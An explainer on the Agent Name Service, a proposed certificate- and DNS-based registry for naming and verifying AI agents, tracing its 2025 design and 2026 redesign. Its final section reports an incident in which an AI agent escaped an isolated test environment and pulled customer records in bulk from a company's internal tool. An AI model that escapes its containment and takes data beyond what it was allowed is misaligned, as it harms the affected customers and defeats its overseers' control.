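# Agent Name Service (ANS): a certificate-backed registry for identifying AI agents

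## Why AI agents need verifiable names, and where ANS came from

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed system for naming AI agents, finding them on the internet and checking who operates them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling services or buying goods, with little human input. Ken Huang, Vineeth Sai Narajala, Idan Habler and Akram Sheriff published the proposal in May 2025. They modeled it on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses, and on the certificates that websites use to prove their names to browsers. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took in ANS on 10 November 2026. By then the design had changed a great deal.

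AI agents need verifiable names when they deal with agents from other companies. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), the draft specification of the redesigned system, describes a company's payment agent that has been told to send $50,000 to a supplier. An invoicing agent gives it a web address and shows a valid certificate for that address. The payment agent has to determine whether the address belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster who registered a similar-looking name. A human clerk might phone the supplier, but an agent working through hundreds of invoices needs evidence that software can check.

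### Four separate questions

That encounter raises four questions. Discovery is about finding an agent's endpoint, the network address where other software can reach it. Identity is about who operates the agent, authorization is about what it may do, and trustworthiness is about how it will behave.

Knowing an agent's endpoint, identity or permissions tells you little about the other two. The fraudster's agent has a working endpoint. Even if the invoicing agent really is the supplier's, the payment agent may still lack permission to send $50,000 without a manager's approval. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that hosts several agent protocols, describes the access token an agent carries as its owner's authority on loan, limited in scope and time and revocable. An agent can therefore have someone's permission without being that person, and proving its identity doesn't show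 that it has any permission.

Behavior is even harder to verify. In a second case from Courtney and colleagues, an honest supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate stays valid and the endpoint stays up, but the code is no longer what the auditors examined. Courtney and colleagues limit the core of ANS to the question "Who are you?" and leave governance and conduct to outside auditors and reputation scores.

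### From a name to an address

On the ordinary internet, DNS handles much of discovery. When a program needs the address of support.example.com, it sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider or employer. If the resolver has no recent copy of the answer, it queries one of the root servers at the top of the system, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers that the owner of example.com has designated, which return the record. In an example from Courtney and colleagues, the record for support.example.com holds the address 192.0.2.50 and a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, so a resolver can reuse the answer for an hour.

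The original DNS protocol gives a resolver no reliable way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, an extension of DNS, adds digital signatures. The owner of a zone (a portion of the name tree, such as example.com) signs its records. The operator of the zone above publishes and signs a fingerprint of the owner's key. A resolver can follow these links up to the root, whose key it already has, and discard any record that fails the check.

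DNSSEC would not save the $50,000, because an attacker who registers a look-alike name can sign its records just as validly as the supplier signs its own. The signatures show that an address came from whoever controls the name, without identifying who that is.

### Keys, certificates and revocation

Public key infrastructure (PKI), the system of keys, certificates and issuers that already secures most websites, is the usual way to connect a name with a party. It starts with a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the message changes, and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. The recipient computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.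 If it does, someone holding the private key signed exactly this message.

So far the recipient has a key but no name for its owner. Anyone can generate a key pair and call it "Acme invoicing", so the recipient also needs a certificate. This is a signed document, in the X.509 format, in which an issuer attests that a particular public key belongs to a particular name.

To get a certificate, the operator's software generates a key pair and writes a certificate signing request (CSR). The request contains the name and the public key, and the software signs it with the private key to show that the applicant holds that key. A Registration Authority (RA) checks the applicant. If the applicant passes, a Certificate Authority (CA) signs and issues the certificate. On the web, one company often does both jobs, but the distinction matters for ANS because the RA admits agents to the system.

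A certificate is only as reliable as the check the issuer makes before granting it. For the most common kind of website certificate, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to place a random value in the domain's DNS records. Courtney and colleagues identify this weakness in their payment case, where the fraudster gets a valid certificate for the look-alike domain because the fraudster controls it. Issuers also offer certificates that require them to verify the organization, but operators rarely use these for the endpoints that agents call.

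The recipient also needs some reason to accept the CA's signature. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of root CAs. A root usually signs certificates for intermediate CAs, and these sign the certificates of ordinary applicants, which produces a chain. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, the first internet draft of the proposal, write out the check as a procedure that repeats itself:

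1. Find the CA that signed the agent's certificate.
2. Check whether the certificate has lost its validity through revocation, and reject it if so.
3. If the signer is a CA that the recipient already trusts, accept the certificate.
4. Otherwise, run the same procedure on the signer's own certificate, and reject the whole chain if it never reaches a trusted CA.

Two agents from different companies can verify each other this way as long as each accepts the root at the end of the other's chain. For websites, the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which roots to trust. A new system for agents needs its own way to decide which roots to trust, which is as much a matter of governance as of cryptography.

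Revocation, in the second step, cancels a certificate before its expiry date. The CA may do this because someone has stolen the private key or the operator has shut down the agent. Recipients then need to find out that the certificate has been revoked. One way is to check the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of revoked serial numbers that the CA publishes at intervals. A recipient can download the list once and check many certificates against it, but that copy won't include certificates revoked after it was published.

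The other method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), is a live query about a single certificate. The answer is usually fresher, but the query requires an extra network request and can reveal to the CA whom the recipient is dealing with. The payment agent must also decide what to do when no answer comes. If it goes ahead, an attacker who can block the query can keep using a stolen key, but if it refuses, an outage at the CA stops the payments.

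### What the agent protocols leave open

None of this is specific to AI. The new development in 2025 was a set of protocols for agents, three of which matter here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects a model to tools and data, so that an agent can query a database or read a calendar. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents communicate with each other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), an A2A agent has an Agent Card, a published file that describes its skills and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and use it to hand over tasks.

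IBM Research launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 to run BeeAI, its open-source agent platform. ACP did much the same job as A2A. On 29 August 2025, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that ACP was merging into A2A and that its team would wind down active development. BeeAI now uses A2A as well. Huang and colleagues had included support for A2A, MCP and ACP in their May proposal, less than four months before the merger was announced.

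They argued for ANS because an agent could have DNS and all these protocols and still not know whom it was dealing with. DNS, they said, mainly maps names to addresses. An extension called DNS-SD also lets programs look up services, the way a laptop finds the printers in an office, but in their view it still lacks detailed descriptions of what an agent can do, a way to verify identity, and a process for tracking an agent from registration through renewal to retirement. Courtney and colleagues also argue that MCP and A2A define how agents communicate but explicitly leave the question of who an agent is for later.

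The argument about DNS was too sweeping. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) describes DNS as a general distributed database that can map a globally unique name to any kind of service identifier, and engineers are still adding new record types. It gives the example of DNS-AID, a rival proposal that puts an agent's capabilities into its domain name, requires DNSSEC, and uses further DNS records to authenticate the agent's endpoint. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) also treats DNS as general infrastructure for finding services. ANS itself moved toward DNS in its 2026 redesign, which ties every agent to a domain name.

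Their point about the protocols has held up better, even though the protocols have improved. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, includes signed Agent Cards. These help against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the endpoint to divert work. But Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, warns that signing a card protects its integrity but does not establish identity. A developer who has verified the signature must still decide whether to give work to the organization behind the key. A2A also has no standard registry, so a developer who does not already know an agent's domain has to pick a catalog and rely on it. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that MCP's maintainers tightened the protocol's rules in 2026 to match how companies deploy OAuth 2.0, a common protocol for delegated access. Those changes mostly improve authorization and do not show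 a developer who is behind an unfamiliar agent.

### Who proposed ANS, and with what standing

Huang heads DistributedApps.ai. In the first draft, Narajala listed Amazon Web Services as his affiliation, Habler listed the financial software company Intuit, and Sheriff listed the network equipment maker Cisco Systems. The four included a disclaimer that the document reflects their own opinions and not necessarily their employers' views, so the affiliations don't indicate corporate backing. Huang later said in a June 2026 Linux Foundation announcement that he was motivated by a worry that agents would spread before anyone built a neutral layer for identity and discovery.

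The work came out in three forms in May 2025. The authors posted a research paper as a preprint on 15 May and submitted an internet draft with the same title the next day. OWASP (2025) also listed a version 1.0 among the new resources in a project newsletter that month. All three describe the 2025 design, with its six-part names and its registry of agents. According to Courtney and colleagues, the paper then appeared at IEEE ICAIC 2026, a conference on AI in cybersecurity. They call its proposal a "conceptual architecture", so the conference publication is not proof of a working system.

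OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community backed by a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance and tools. In March 2025, OWASP (2025) expanded its list of the top ten risks of language models into the GenAI Security Project and gave the project flagship status. ANS came out of that project's Agentic Security Initiative. The OWASP name brought ANS attention, but some readers overestimated what it meant. InfoQ's *Introducing ANS*, a June 2025 trade report for software developers, said that OWASP had introduced "a new standard", while OWASP calls ANS a "framework" on its page for *Agent Name Service (ANS) for Secure AI Agent Discovery v1.0*. OWASP's backing means that a known security community considered the proposal worth developing and publishing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt ANS. The backing is also not entirely independent,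 since by April 2026 Narajala and Habler were listing OWASP as their own affiliation.

ANS was submitted as an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards and publishes them in a series of documents called RFCs. Anyone can submit a draft, as the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page explains, and a draft has no formal status unless, for instance, a working group adopts it or it is approved as an RFC. Neither happened to the ANS draft. The draft is labeled an "Independent Submission" with "Experimental" as its intended status, but the IETF's record for the draft by Huang and colleagues lists no publication stream and no intended status. Even if it had become an RFC by the independent route, it would not have been an IETF standard, because independent RFCs do not need the agreement of the IETF community.

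IETF drafts expire after six months at most. The original ANS draft expired in November 2025, and the IETF now lists the draft of the 2026 redesign as its replacement. Both are independent submissions, so neither version of ANS is an IETF standard.

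## The 2025 design: names, registration and lookup

In the 2025 design, an agent's name, called an ANSName, has six parts and also serves as a short description of the agent. Huang and colleagues give the example a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa, for an imaginary company's translation agent.

| Field | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | a2a | The protocol the agent uses to communicate |
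| Agent ID | textProcessor | The provider's label for the agent |
| Capability | DocumentTranslation | The main service the agent offers |
| Provider | AcmeCorp | The organization that offers the agent |
| Version | 2.1 | The release of the agent |
| Extension | hipaa | An optional note about this deployment |

HIPAA is the US health privacy law, so the last field suggests the agent can handle medical records. But the provider picks the label, and nothing in the format proves that AcmeCorp complies with the law. Huang and colleagues say extensions should not carry core identity, and suggest a list of reserved words to make misuse harder.

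The version in the example, "2.1", breaks the paper's own rule that versions must follow semantic versioning, which uses three numbers (major, minor and patch). The registration format enforces this rule with a pattern, so a registry that applied the pattern would reject "2.1". AcmeCorp could register version 2.1.0 instead.

The dots are a harder problem because they separate the fields and also occur inside the version. Software can parse v2.1.0.hipaa by taking the three numbers as the version and the rest as the extension. But semantic versioning also allows pre-release labels that contain dots, such as "rc.1" (release candidate 1) in 2.1.0-rc.1. In v2.1.0-rc.1.hipaa, everything after the "v" is a valid version number, so software can't determine whether "hipaa" is the extension or part of the label. The 2026 redesign avoids this with a simpler name that allows only numbers in the version.

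### Registration, renewal and revocation

To register the translator, AcmeCorp deals with the RA, which in turn deals with the CA and the Agent Registry (the database that answers lookups):

1. AcmeCorp's software sends the RA the agent's details and a certificate signing request.
2. The RA checks AcmeCorp's identity and the details against the registry's policies, either automatically or with a human reviewer.
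3. If the check succeeds, the RA forwards the signing request to the CA, which issues a certificate.
4. The RA stores the certificate and the details in the Agent Registry and sends AcmeCorp a confirmation.

The value of the certificate depends mostly on step 2. Huang and colleagues mention domain validation, organizational checks and manual review as possible checks but don't set a minimum. One registry could require company documents while another accepted an email address, and both could issue names in the same format.

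The message format doesn't fit these steps. Huang and colleagues define the fields of the registration request in a machine-readable JSON schema. The schema requires a finished certificate, with its subject and issuer, and has no field for a signing request. AcmeCorp would need the certificate before it could send the request that is supposed to produce it. In the threat analysis, the agent also presents a valid certificate at registration. That would work if agents brought certificates from outside CAs, but then the RA would no longer control what the issuer had checked or whether the certificate covered the ANSName.

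AcmeCorp has to renew before its registration or certificate expires. The RA checks that the agent still complies with its policies, then gets a new certificate from the CA. If AcmeCorp retires the agent or loses control of its key, the registry removes or flags the entry, and the CA revokes the certificate.

### Protocol adapters

A2A, MCP and ACP each describe agents and tools in their own way. The 2025 design uses a plug-in adapter for each protocol to convert these descriptions into the registry's format. Huang and colleagues give the example of an MCP tool that classifies the sentiment of a text. Its description lists the input it accepts, the output it returns and a web address. The MCP adapter reads the description and stores its contents in a part of the record reserved for protocol-specific data. For AcmeCorp's translator, the A2A adapter would do the same with the Agent Card.

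The adapters translate metadata, not live messages. An A2A agent can find an MCP tool in the registry and check its certificate, but it must also support MCP or go through a gateway to use the tool. Because adapters read files that strangers submit, Huang and colleagues require developers to write them in memory-safe languages, which rule out a common class of security flaws.

### Looking up an agent

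Suppose a clinic's records agent wants AcmeCorp's translator, in version 2.1.0 or any later release below 3.0.0. The registry holds versions 2.1.0 and 2.4.0 and a release candidate, 3.0.0-rc.1. The lookup runs as follows:

1. The ANS service splits the name into its six fields.
2. It searches the registry for agents with the same protocol, agent ID, capability and provider. If there are none, it returns an error.
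3. It sorts the matches from the highest version to the lowest and takes the first one in the clinic's range, 2.4.0.
4. It fetches that agent's endpoint record, which consists of the data, a signature and the agent's certificate.
5. It checks the signature with the registry's public key, then checks the agent's certificate chain, including revocation.
6. If both checks succeed, it returns the endpoint.

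The response includes the signature and the certificate, so the clinic's agent can repeat the checks itself instead of relying on the ANS service. It then contacts the translator directly over A2A, and ANS plays no further part.

Huang and colleagues also give pseudocode for the lookup, and software that followed it exactly would sometimes return the wrong agent. The pseudocode compares versions only if it finds several matches, so the clinic would get 1.0.0 if that were the only release in the registry. It ignores the extension when matching, so a request for the "hipaa" deployment could return a test deployment. After choosing 2.4.0, it fetches the record by agent ID alone, although 2.1.0 has the same ID and another company's agent might too. If the clinic accepted any version, it would get the release candidate, although Huang and colleagues want stable releases to come first.

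Competent programmers would notice and repair these faults, but they might do so differently, and the same name could then lead to different agents in different registries. The response format could also cause confusion, because its sample endpoint is another ANSName rather than the network address one would expect.

### Searching by capability alone

The published lookup can't find agents by capability alone, although Huang and colleagues present capability discovery as a main reason for building ANS when DNS already exists. If the clinic wanted an agent that translates documents but hadn't heard of AcmeCorp, for instance, it couldn't search for one. The algorithm matches on agent ID, provider and capability, and the request format requires all three, along with the protocol and version. The only request type is "resolve", which looks up a name. Huang and colleagues mention optional capability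 filters, but only as an addition to a query that already contains the full name.

A month later, the same four authors relied on the missing search in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025). In their example, a legal agent needs a confidential contract translated from English to French within 24 hours. It queries ANS for French translation with legal specialization, gets four candidates and chooses a government-certified one. They write that ANS needs enhancements to support such queries, including an index of capability descriptions and matching by meaning as well as by exact words. In November 2025, *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks* (Huang, 2025) still listed richer capability search as future work.

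*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) shows one way to support searching for agents by capability. Each agent registers under its full capability path, such as workflow/approval/invoice, and under every broader path above it. A search for workflow/approval then finds all the approval agents without needing their IDs, but the searcher still has to query each organization separately.

### A revoked agent in the cache

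To avoid repeated lookups, the clinic's agent can keep a record for as long as the registry allows. Huang and colleagues recommend a default of 300 seconds. Suppose the clinic looks up the translator at 12:00:00, and at 12:00:01 the CA revokes the certificate because someone has stolen the private key. The clinic can keep using its copy until 12:05:00. During those 299 seconds, an impostor who holds the key and can divert the clinic's traffic could still pass as AcmeCorp's translator.

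The exposure ends at the next lookup if the registry has removed the entry or the CA answers a live status query. It can last much longer if the ANS service relies on a revocation list. If the CA publishes the list every hour, the service could still accept the revoked certificate just before the next list comes out, and the clinic could then keep that record for another five minutes, making the total exposure about 65 minutes.

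A shorter lifetime narrows the gap but requires more lookups. An agent in constant use needs 288 a day at 300 seconds and 2,880 at 30 seconds. The clinic could also check the certificate's status each time it opened a connection, although the lookup procedure doesn't require this. Huang and colleagues let each registry adjust the lifetime and require the registry to send it with every endpoint. But their response format has no field for the lifetime, so developers would have to invent one.

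### Can ANS verify what an agent can do?

A certificate doesn't show whether AcmeCorp's agent translates well. OWASP lists zero-knowledge proofs among the security measures in ANS, as a way to validate capabilities. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest verifier always accepts a valid proof and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false statement.

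Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that proves it has access to a patient database without revealing its query or any patient data. One way to do this is for the hospital to sign a credential for the agent. The agent's software expresses the statement "I hold a credential signed with this hospital's key" as a set of equations, then uses the credential as a secret input to compute a short proof. The verifier checks the proof against public values without seeing the credential.

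This works because holding a credential, unlike translating documents well, is a precise mathematical condition. The paper's sample configuration names Groth16, an established proof method, and gives it the condition "agent.hasCapability(c)", but Huang and colleagues never define how software would evaluate that condition. A testing body could sign a credential certifying that the translator is competent, and the agent could prove that it holds that credential. The verifier would then rely on the testing body, and the proof would add privacy but no new evidence of skill. Proofs can also show that a particular computation was done correctly, but a correct computation can still produce a bad translation.

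Huang and colleagues propose that the registry continue to check agents' capabilities by sending them challenges. For example, the registry sends a sentiment-analysis agent a text with a known sentiment, and the agent returns a label (positive, negative or neutral) with a confidence score. If the label is right and the score fits the agent's claimed accuracy, the registry treats the capability as validated "for that specific challenge". A wrong answer can lead to more challenges or revocation.

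One correct answer is weak evidence, since an agent that guesses among three labels is right a third of the time. Ten independent challenges would expose the guessing agent, which has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing them all. They are less effective at distinguishing a good agent from a mediocre one. An agent with 80% accuracy would pass all ten about 11% of the time, while an honest agent with 95% accuracy would fail at least one about 40% of the time, so a registry that revoked agents after a single mistake would soon remove many good ones.

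Challenges also measure only how the agent behaves during the registry's tests. An operator who recognized the test texts could forward them to a better service and use a cheaper one for customers. Translation is harder to test than sentiment analysis because a text has many acceptable translations. Even a perfect score would not show that AcmeCorp keeps the clinic's documents confidential.

Huang and colleagues respond that the registry provides only a baseline. Before every interaction, the requesting agent has to verify the other agent's card and confirm that its capabilities fit the job, if necessary by testing the other agent on sample tasks. This is sound advice, but it leaves the hardest part of the check to the party that came to ANS for help. The registry would keep a history of challenge results that could be useful to the clinic, but the lookup response has no field for it.

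Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, describe ANS as "primarily a naming and secure discovery layer". They have an interest in the comparison because they are promoting a rival system that verifies capabilities, but their description fits the 2025 design. In slides for a March 2026 workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, Huang and colleagues themselves listed zero-knowledge proofs for advertising capabilities as a future direction.

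### Threats the authors considered

Huang and colleagues analyze the design with MAESTRO, a framework that sorts threats to AI agents into seven layers, from the underlying model to the whole agent ecosystem. The first threat they consider is impersonation, which the design counters with a certificate and proof that the agent holds the matching private key. This stops an outsider from posing as AcmeCorp's registered agent, but someone could still register an agent under a misleading name.

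Registry poisoning means getting false data into the Agent Registry, such as a wrong endpoint for the translator. To prevent it, Huang and colleagues rely on strict checks by the RA, access controls on the database and signed responses. The signatures protect a record only after it leaves the registry, so if the false endpoint is already in the database, the registry will sign it like any other. The 2025 design also has no public record in which AcmeCorp could spot the change. The 2026 redesign adds a transparency log to address this.

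Agents sign their messages, and preferably send them over encrypted connections on which both sides present certificates, to protect against attackers who intercept and alter messages. The registry is spread over many servers and limits how many requests each client can make, both standard defenses against floods of traffic meant to knock it offline.

Lookups can also leak information. If a drug company looks up several agents that specialize in merger paperwork, the registry's operator can guess that it is planning a merger. Huang and colleagues suggest private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets a client fetch a record without revealing which one, and relays that hide who is asking. They also want the registry to analyze query patterns and block suspicious queries. These aims conflict because hiding queries from the registry leaves it little to analyze, and the paper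 doesn't explain how to combine them.

### Squatting, scale and governance

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled who gets which name. The provider field is plain text with no link to a domain or a company register, so a squatter could claim "AcmeCorp" before the real company did. Two honest companies called Acme could both want the name, and someone else could register "AcmeC0rp" with a zero. Capability names are also unsettled, since nobody has decided whether a translator should use "DocumentTranslation" or some other term. They say a body similar to ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, might be needed to manage provider and capability names. They leave future policy to determine who settles disputes, who runs the root CA and who pays.

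The ANS paper says the registry may have to support billions of agents. It compares five main ways to build the registry, from a single central database to a blockchain, and rates each as low, medium or high on qualities such as speed and cost. A central registry is simple, but a single failure can take down the whole registry. Separate registries that cooperate avoid this, but they need common formats and CAs that they all accept, or they become isolated from one another.

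The ratings are Huang and colleagues' own judgments. Although the paper mentions "high performance and scalability", it reports no measurements of lookup speed, registration rate or behavior under load. Huang and colleagues leave those benchmarks to future work, and the March 2026 slides still listed them as future work. They also defer formal verification, which would mean modeling the registration and lookup procedures mathematically and proving that they have the intended security properties. Anyone building that model would first have to decide whether an agent registers with a signing request or a finished certificate.

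## The 2026 redesign: domain names, two certificates and a public log

The 2026 redesign settles that point by requiring a certificate signing request with every registration. More importantly, it ties each agent to a domain name that its operator controls. An ANSName now consists of a fixed prefix, a version and a domain, as in ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com. ANS no longer has to decide who may call itself "AcmeCorp", because the domain name system already assigns each domain to a single holder.

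Courtney and colleagues move an agent's capability out of its name and into its registration data, where their example, a customer support agent, lists functions such as "Lookup Order". They also move the protocol adapters out of the registry and into a software development kit (SDK) that developers run themselves. The RA then receives the same data format whatever protocol an agent uses, which makes the RA simpler and gives attackers fewer ways in.

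The 2025 design promised search by capability but didn't define it. The redesign leaves search to independent companies, and anyone can build a search service from the public stream of the RA's signed events. The sample event in the draft doesn't list the agent's functions, so a search service would have to fetch the agent's own description from the address in its DNS records.

The April 2026 version of the draft was due to expire on 15 October, and the Linux Foundation project now maintains the specification. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written digest of a French trade report, lists seven documents, ANS-0 to ANS-6, covering identity, registration, versioned naming, DNS publication, the log, integrity monitoring and authentication between agents. Sugue's *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI* (2026) gives a similar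 list. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, uses the same name format as the April draft.

The outline of the design has therefore carried over, but the details could still change. The website describes the specifications as "drafts under active development", and Le Fil IA reports that they are all at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. On 16 November a GoDaddy employee proposed changing their status to "Active", but the project had not accepted the change by 19 November.

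### Registering an agent

Suppose a retailer runs the support agent and wants to register version 1.5.0. In the April draft, registration works as follows:

1. The retailer's software sends the RA the domain, the version, at least one endpoint and a signing request for an identity certificate.
2. The RA checks that the retailer controls support.example.com. It uses ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment), a protocol that automates the random-value test for ordinary website certificates. The retailer's software can place the value in the domain's DNS records or on its web server.
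3. A public CA issues a server certificate for support.example.com, unless the retailer already has one. A private CA issues the identity certificate for the full ANSName, including the version.
4. The RA signs a record of the registration and submits it to the transparency log. From then on, the retailer can revoke the registration but can't erase it.
5. The RA returns the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which the retailer publishes.

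Courtney and colleagues contradict themselves about the order of the last two steps. In another part of the draft, the RA verifies the DNS records before the agent becomes active, and the sample log entry lists those records as already in place. If the log entry comes first, the log could show an agent as active when its DNS records are missing or wrong.

The agent needs two certificates because public CA rules prohibit ans:// names in website certificates. The split also lets ordinary web software keep connecting when the version changes, since each new version gets its own identity certificate but the server certificate stays the same. The support agent presents its identity certificate when it calls another agent, and its server certificate when another agent calls it. In the second case, the caller has to check the log to find out which version is registered.

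The drawback is that browsers and operating systems don't trust the private CA, so the SDK installs the root certificate of the first RA's private CA. Courtney and colleagues want a shared registry to later distribute the root certificates of all approved RAs. Whoever ran that registry would have much the same power over agents as browser makers have over websites.

Every change to an agent's software or capabilities requires a new version and a new registration. A retailer that rolls back a faulty update must register the old code under a new version number. The SDK reduces this to a single command, but the RA still has to process each request. The draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour, which has to cover every update to every agent an RA serves.

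The retailer could also sell its domain before the seven-month sample registration expires. The RA repeats the domain check only at each renewal and each new version, so Courtney and colleagues want a monitoring service to watch the domain registrar's records for a new owner. If control has changed, the RA must revoke the old registration.

The same service compares the agent's live DNS records with the copies in the log. It could detect, for example, that someone had redirected the support agent's record to a malicious site. The target is to detect such changes within 24 hours, which is a long time for an agent that handles payments. The RA must not act on one monitor's report, because a malicious monitor could use false reports to shut down a competitor. It waits for several reports, checks the evidence itself and then tells search services to hide the agent. It can undo that step, unlike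 a revocation.

### How the log proves an entry

A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't alter or remove them without detection. The retailer can monitor the log for registrations of its domain that it didn't request.

The log's software computes a hash of each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root. Changing any entry would change the root.

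Each round halves the number of hashes, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 rounds (2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion). To prove that the support agent's entry is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof, which contains the one hash that the client is missing in each round. The client hashes the entry, hashes the result together with the first hash in the proof, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log.

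A client can check one entry among a billion with a proof of 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, plus the entry itself and the signature. The log in the draft's example has about 9.9 million entries, so 24 hashes would be enough. The operator can also provide a consistency proof, which links an older root to a newer one and shows that the operator only added entries in between.

An inclusion proof doesn't show that a registration is still valid. If the retailer revokes version 1.5.0, the RA adds a revocation to the log, but the original entry remains and its proof still works. In Courtney and colleagues' design, a client making a high-assurance check confirms the agent's current state against the latest entry. An agent can also attach a proof to its published description so that clients can verify it without contacting the log. A client that relied only on the attached proof would miss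 a later revocation, as could a client with a cached record in the 2025 design.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold

Courtney and colleagues define three levels of verification:

| Tier | What the client checks | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate | A public CA issued it for this domain |
| Silver | Bronze, plus a DANE record | The domain's owner published a matching fingerprint |
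| Gold | Silver, plus the transparency log | The log contains a registration with this certificate |

A tier describes the checks a client has made, so two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent. Bronze covers the checks a browser makes for any secure website and provides no evidence specific to ANS.

DANE (DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities) protects against a CA that issues a certificate to the wrong party. Suppose an attacker tricks a public CA into issuing a certificate for support.example.com and diverts a client's traffic. The client's ordinary check would succeed, because it accepts certificates from any CA on its list. With DANE, the retailer publishes a hash of its real certificate in the domain's DNS records. The client hashes the certificate the server presents and rejects it because the hash doesn't match the published one.

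DANE depends on DNSSEC, because an attacker who could forge the DNS record could also replace the hash. A client that can't confirm the record with DNSSEC must ignore it and fall back to the ordinary certificate check, which is Bronze. The client can still consult the log, but it can't reach Gold, which includes the DANE check, and the draft has no name for Bronze plus a log check. During registration, the RA warns an operator whose domain lacks DNSSEC but registers the agent anyway.

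Most domains lack a complete chain of DNSSEC signatures. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts the share that had one in 2025 at 7%. Jantzen and Thomassen (2025), in *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation*, give 8%, and 18% for the top 1,000 domains. StatDNS's *TLD Zone File Statistics April 2026 Reports* (2026) counts about 6.9 million signed domains among the 161 million in .com, or 4.3%. The share is about 60% in Sweden's .se and 53% in Switzerland's .ch, both of which have automated part of the setup. Elsewhere, setup is often still manual, and a mistake can make a domain unreachable.

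These figures cover all kinds of domains, so they don't predict how many ANS operators will use DNSSEC. An operator can turn it on before registering an agent, and a typical company with a .com address would have to do so before anyone could verify its agent beyond Bronze. Clients also need a resolver that checks the signatures, and APNIC puts the global validation rate at 36%. Some clients may skip DANE, since the documentation for an ANS software library, docs.rs' *ans verify*, lists it as optional.

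### The look-alike supplier

An ANS registration doesn't stop the $50,000 payment fraud that Courtney and colleagues describe at the start of their draft. The fraudster controls the look-alike domain, so they can get both certificates and appear in the log. If they also set up DNSSEC, the payment agent can complete every check up to Gold.

The payment agent can reject a similar domain name if it already has the supplier's domain on file, for instance from a contract, because software compares names character by character. An ordinary website certificate is enough for that comparison. The harder cases are a new supplier and a message saying that an existing supplier has changed domains.

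For such cases, the registration form has an optional field for a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code that identifies a company whatever domains it uses. The payment agent could compare the LEI in the registration with the one in its accounts. LEIs are public, however, so the fraudster could copy the supplier's code. The field is useful only if someone verifies that the applicant represents that company. Courtney and colleagues mention a separate check of the organization's identity "when applicable", but don't explain how that check would verify an LEI. An operator can also use a server certificate from a CA that has verified the organization, but this is optional too.

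The supplier could also search the log for names that resemble its own and warn its customers. If the warning came too late, investigators would still have a dated record of the fraudster's registration.

### The silent model update

The draft also considers an honest supplier that quietly updates its model after an audit without registering a new version. This breaks the rules, but an outsider would have no direct way to tell. If the auditors examined version 1.5.0, the entry for that version is still valid, and a client can still reach Gold.

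The log entry holds the domain, the declared version and the fingerprints of the certificates. The RA is also supposed to add a hash of the agent's metadata if the supplier submits any, although the sample entry has no field for it. A monitor could use that hash to detect changes to the agent's published description. But the supplier can put a new model behind the same endpoint without changing the description.

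Courtney and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that ANS can prove "which version was declared and when". They are less careful in their security analysis, where they say the identity certificate binds "a specific code version" to a domain. It binds only a version number, which the supplier chooses.

The redesign leaves verification of the running software to future work. One proposed option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a measurement of the code it has loaded. The measurement could show that the supplier is still running the program the auditors examined. It would show less if that program sent its requests to a model hosted by another company, because the host could change the model without changing the supplier's code.

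The log does commit the supplier to a dated public statement. Customers would have to discover the change some other way, but they could then use the log to show that the supplier had still been declaring version 1.5.0.

### An agent with no name

ANS can identify an agent only if the agent presents a name. In October 2026, an AI agent gained access to an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login and access software, and retrieved customer records in bulk. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported that someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework but didn't identify the owner.

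A security researcher then contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility, which is how the company learned who owned the agent. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent had escaped from an isolated environment where the researcher was running security tests. The researcher supplied request details and timestamps, and WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched them to the company's logs. By then, at least nine days had passed since the agent's first confirmed access on 25 October.

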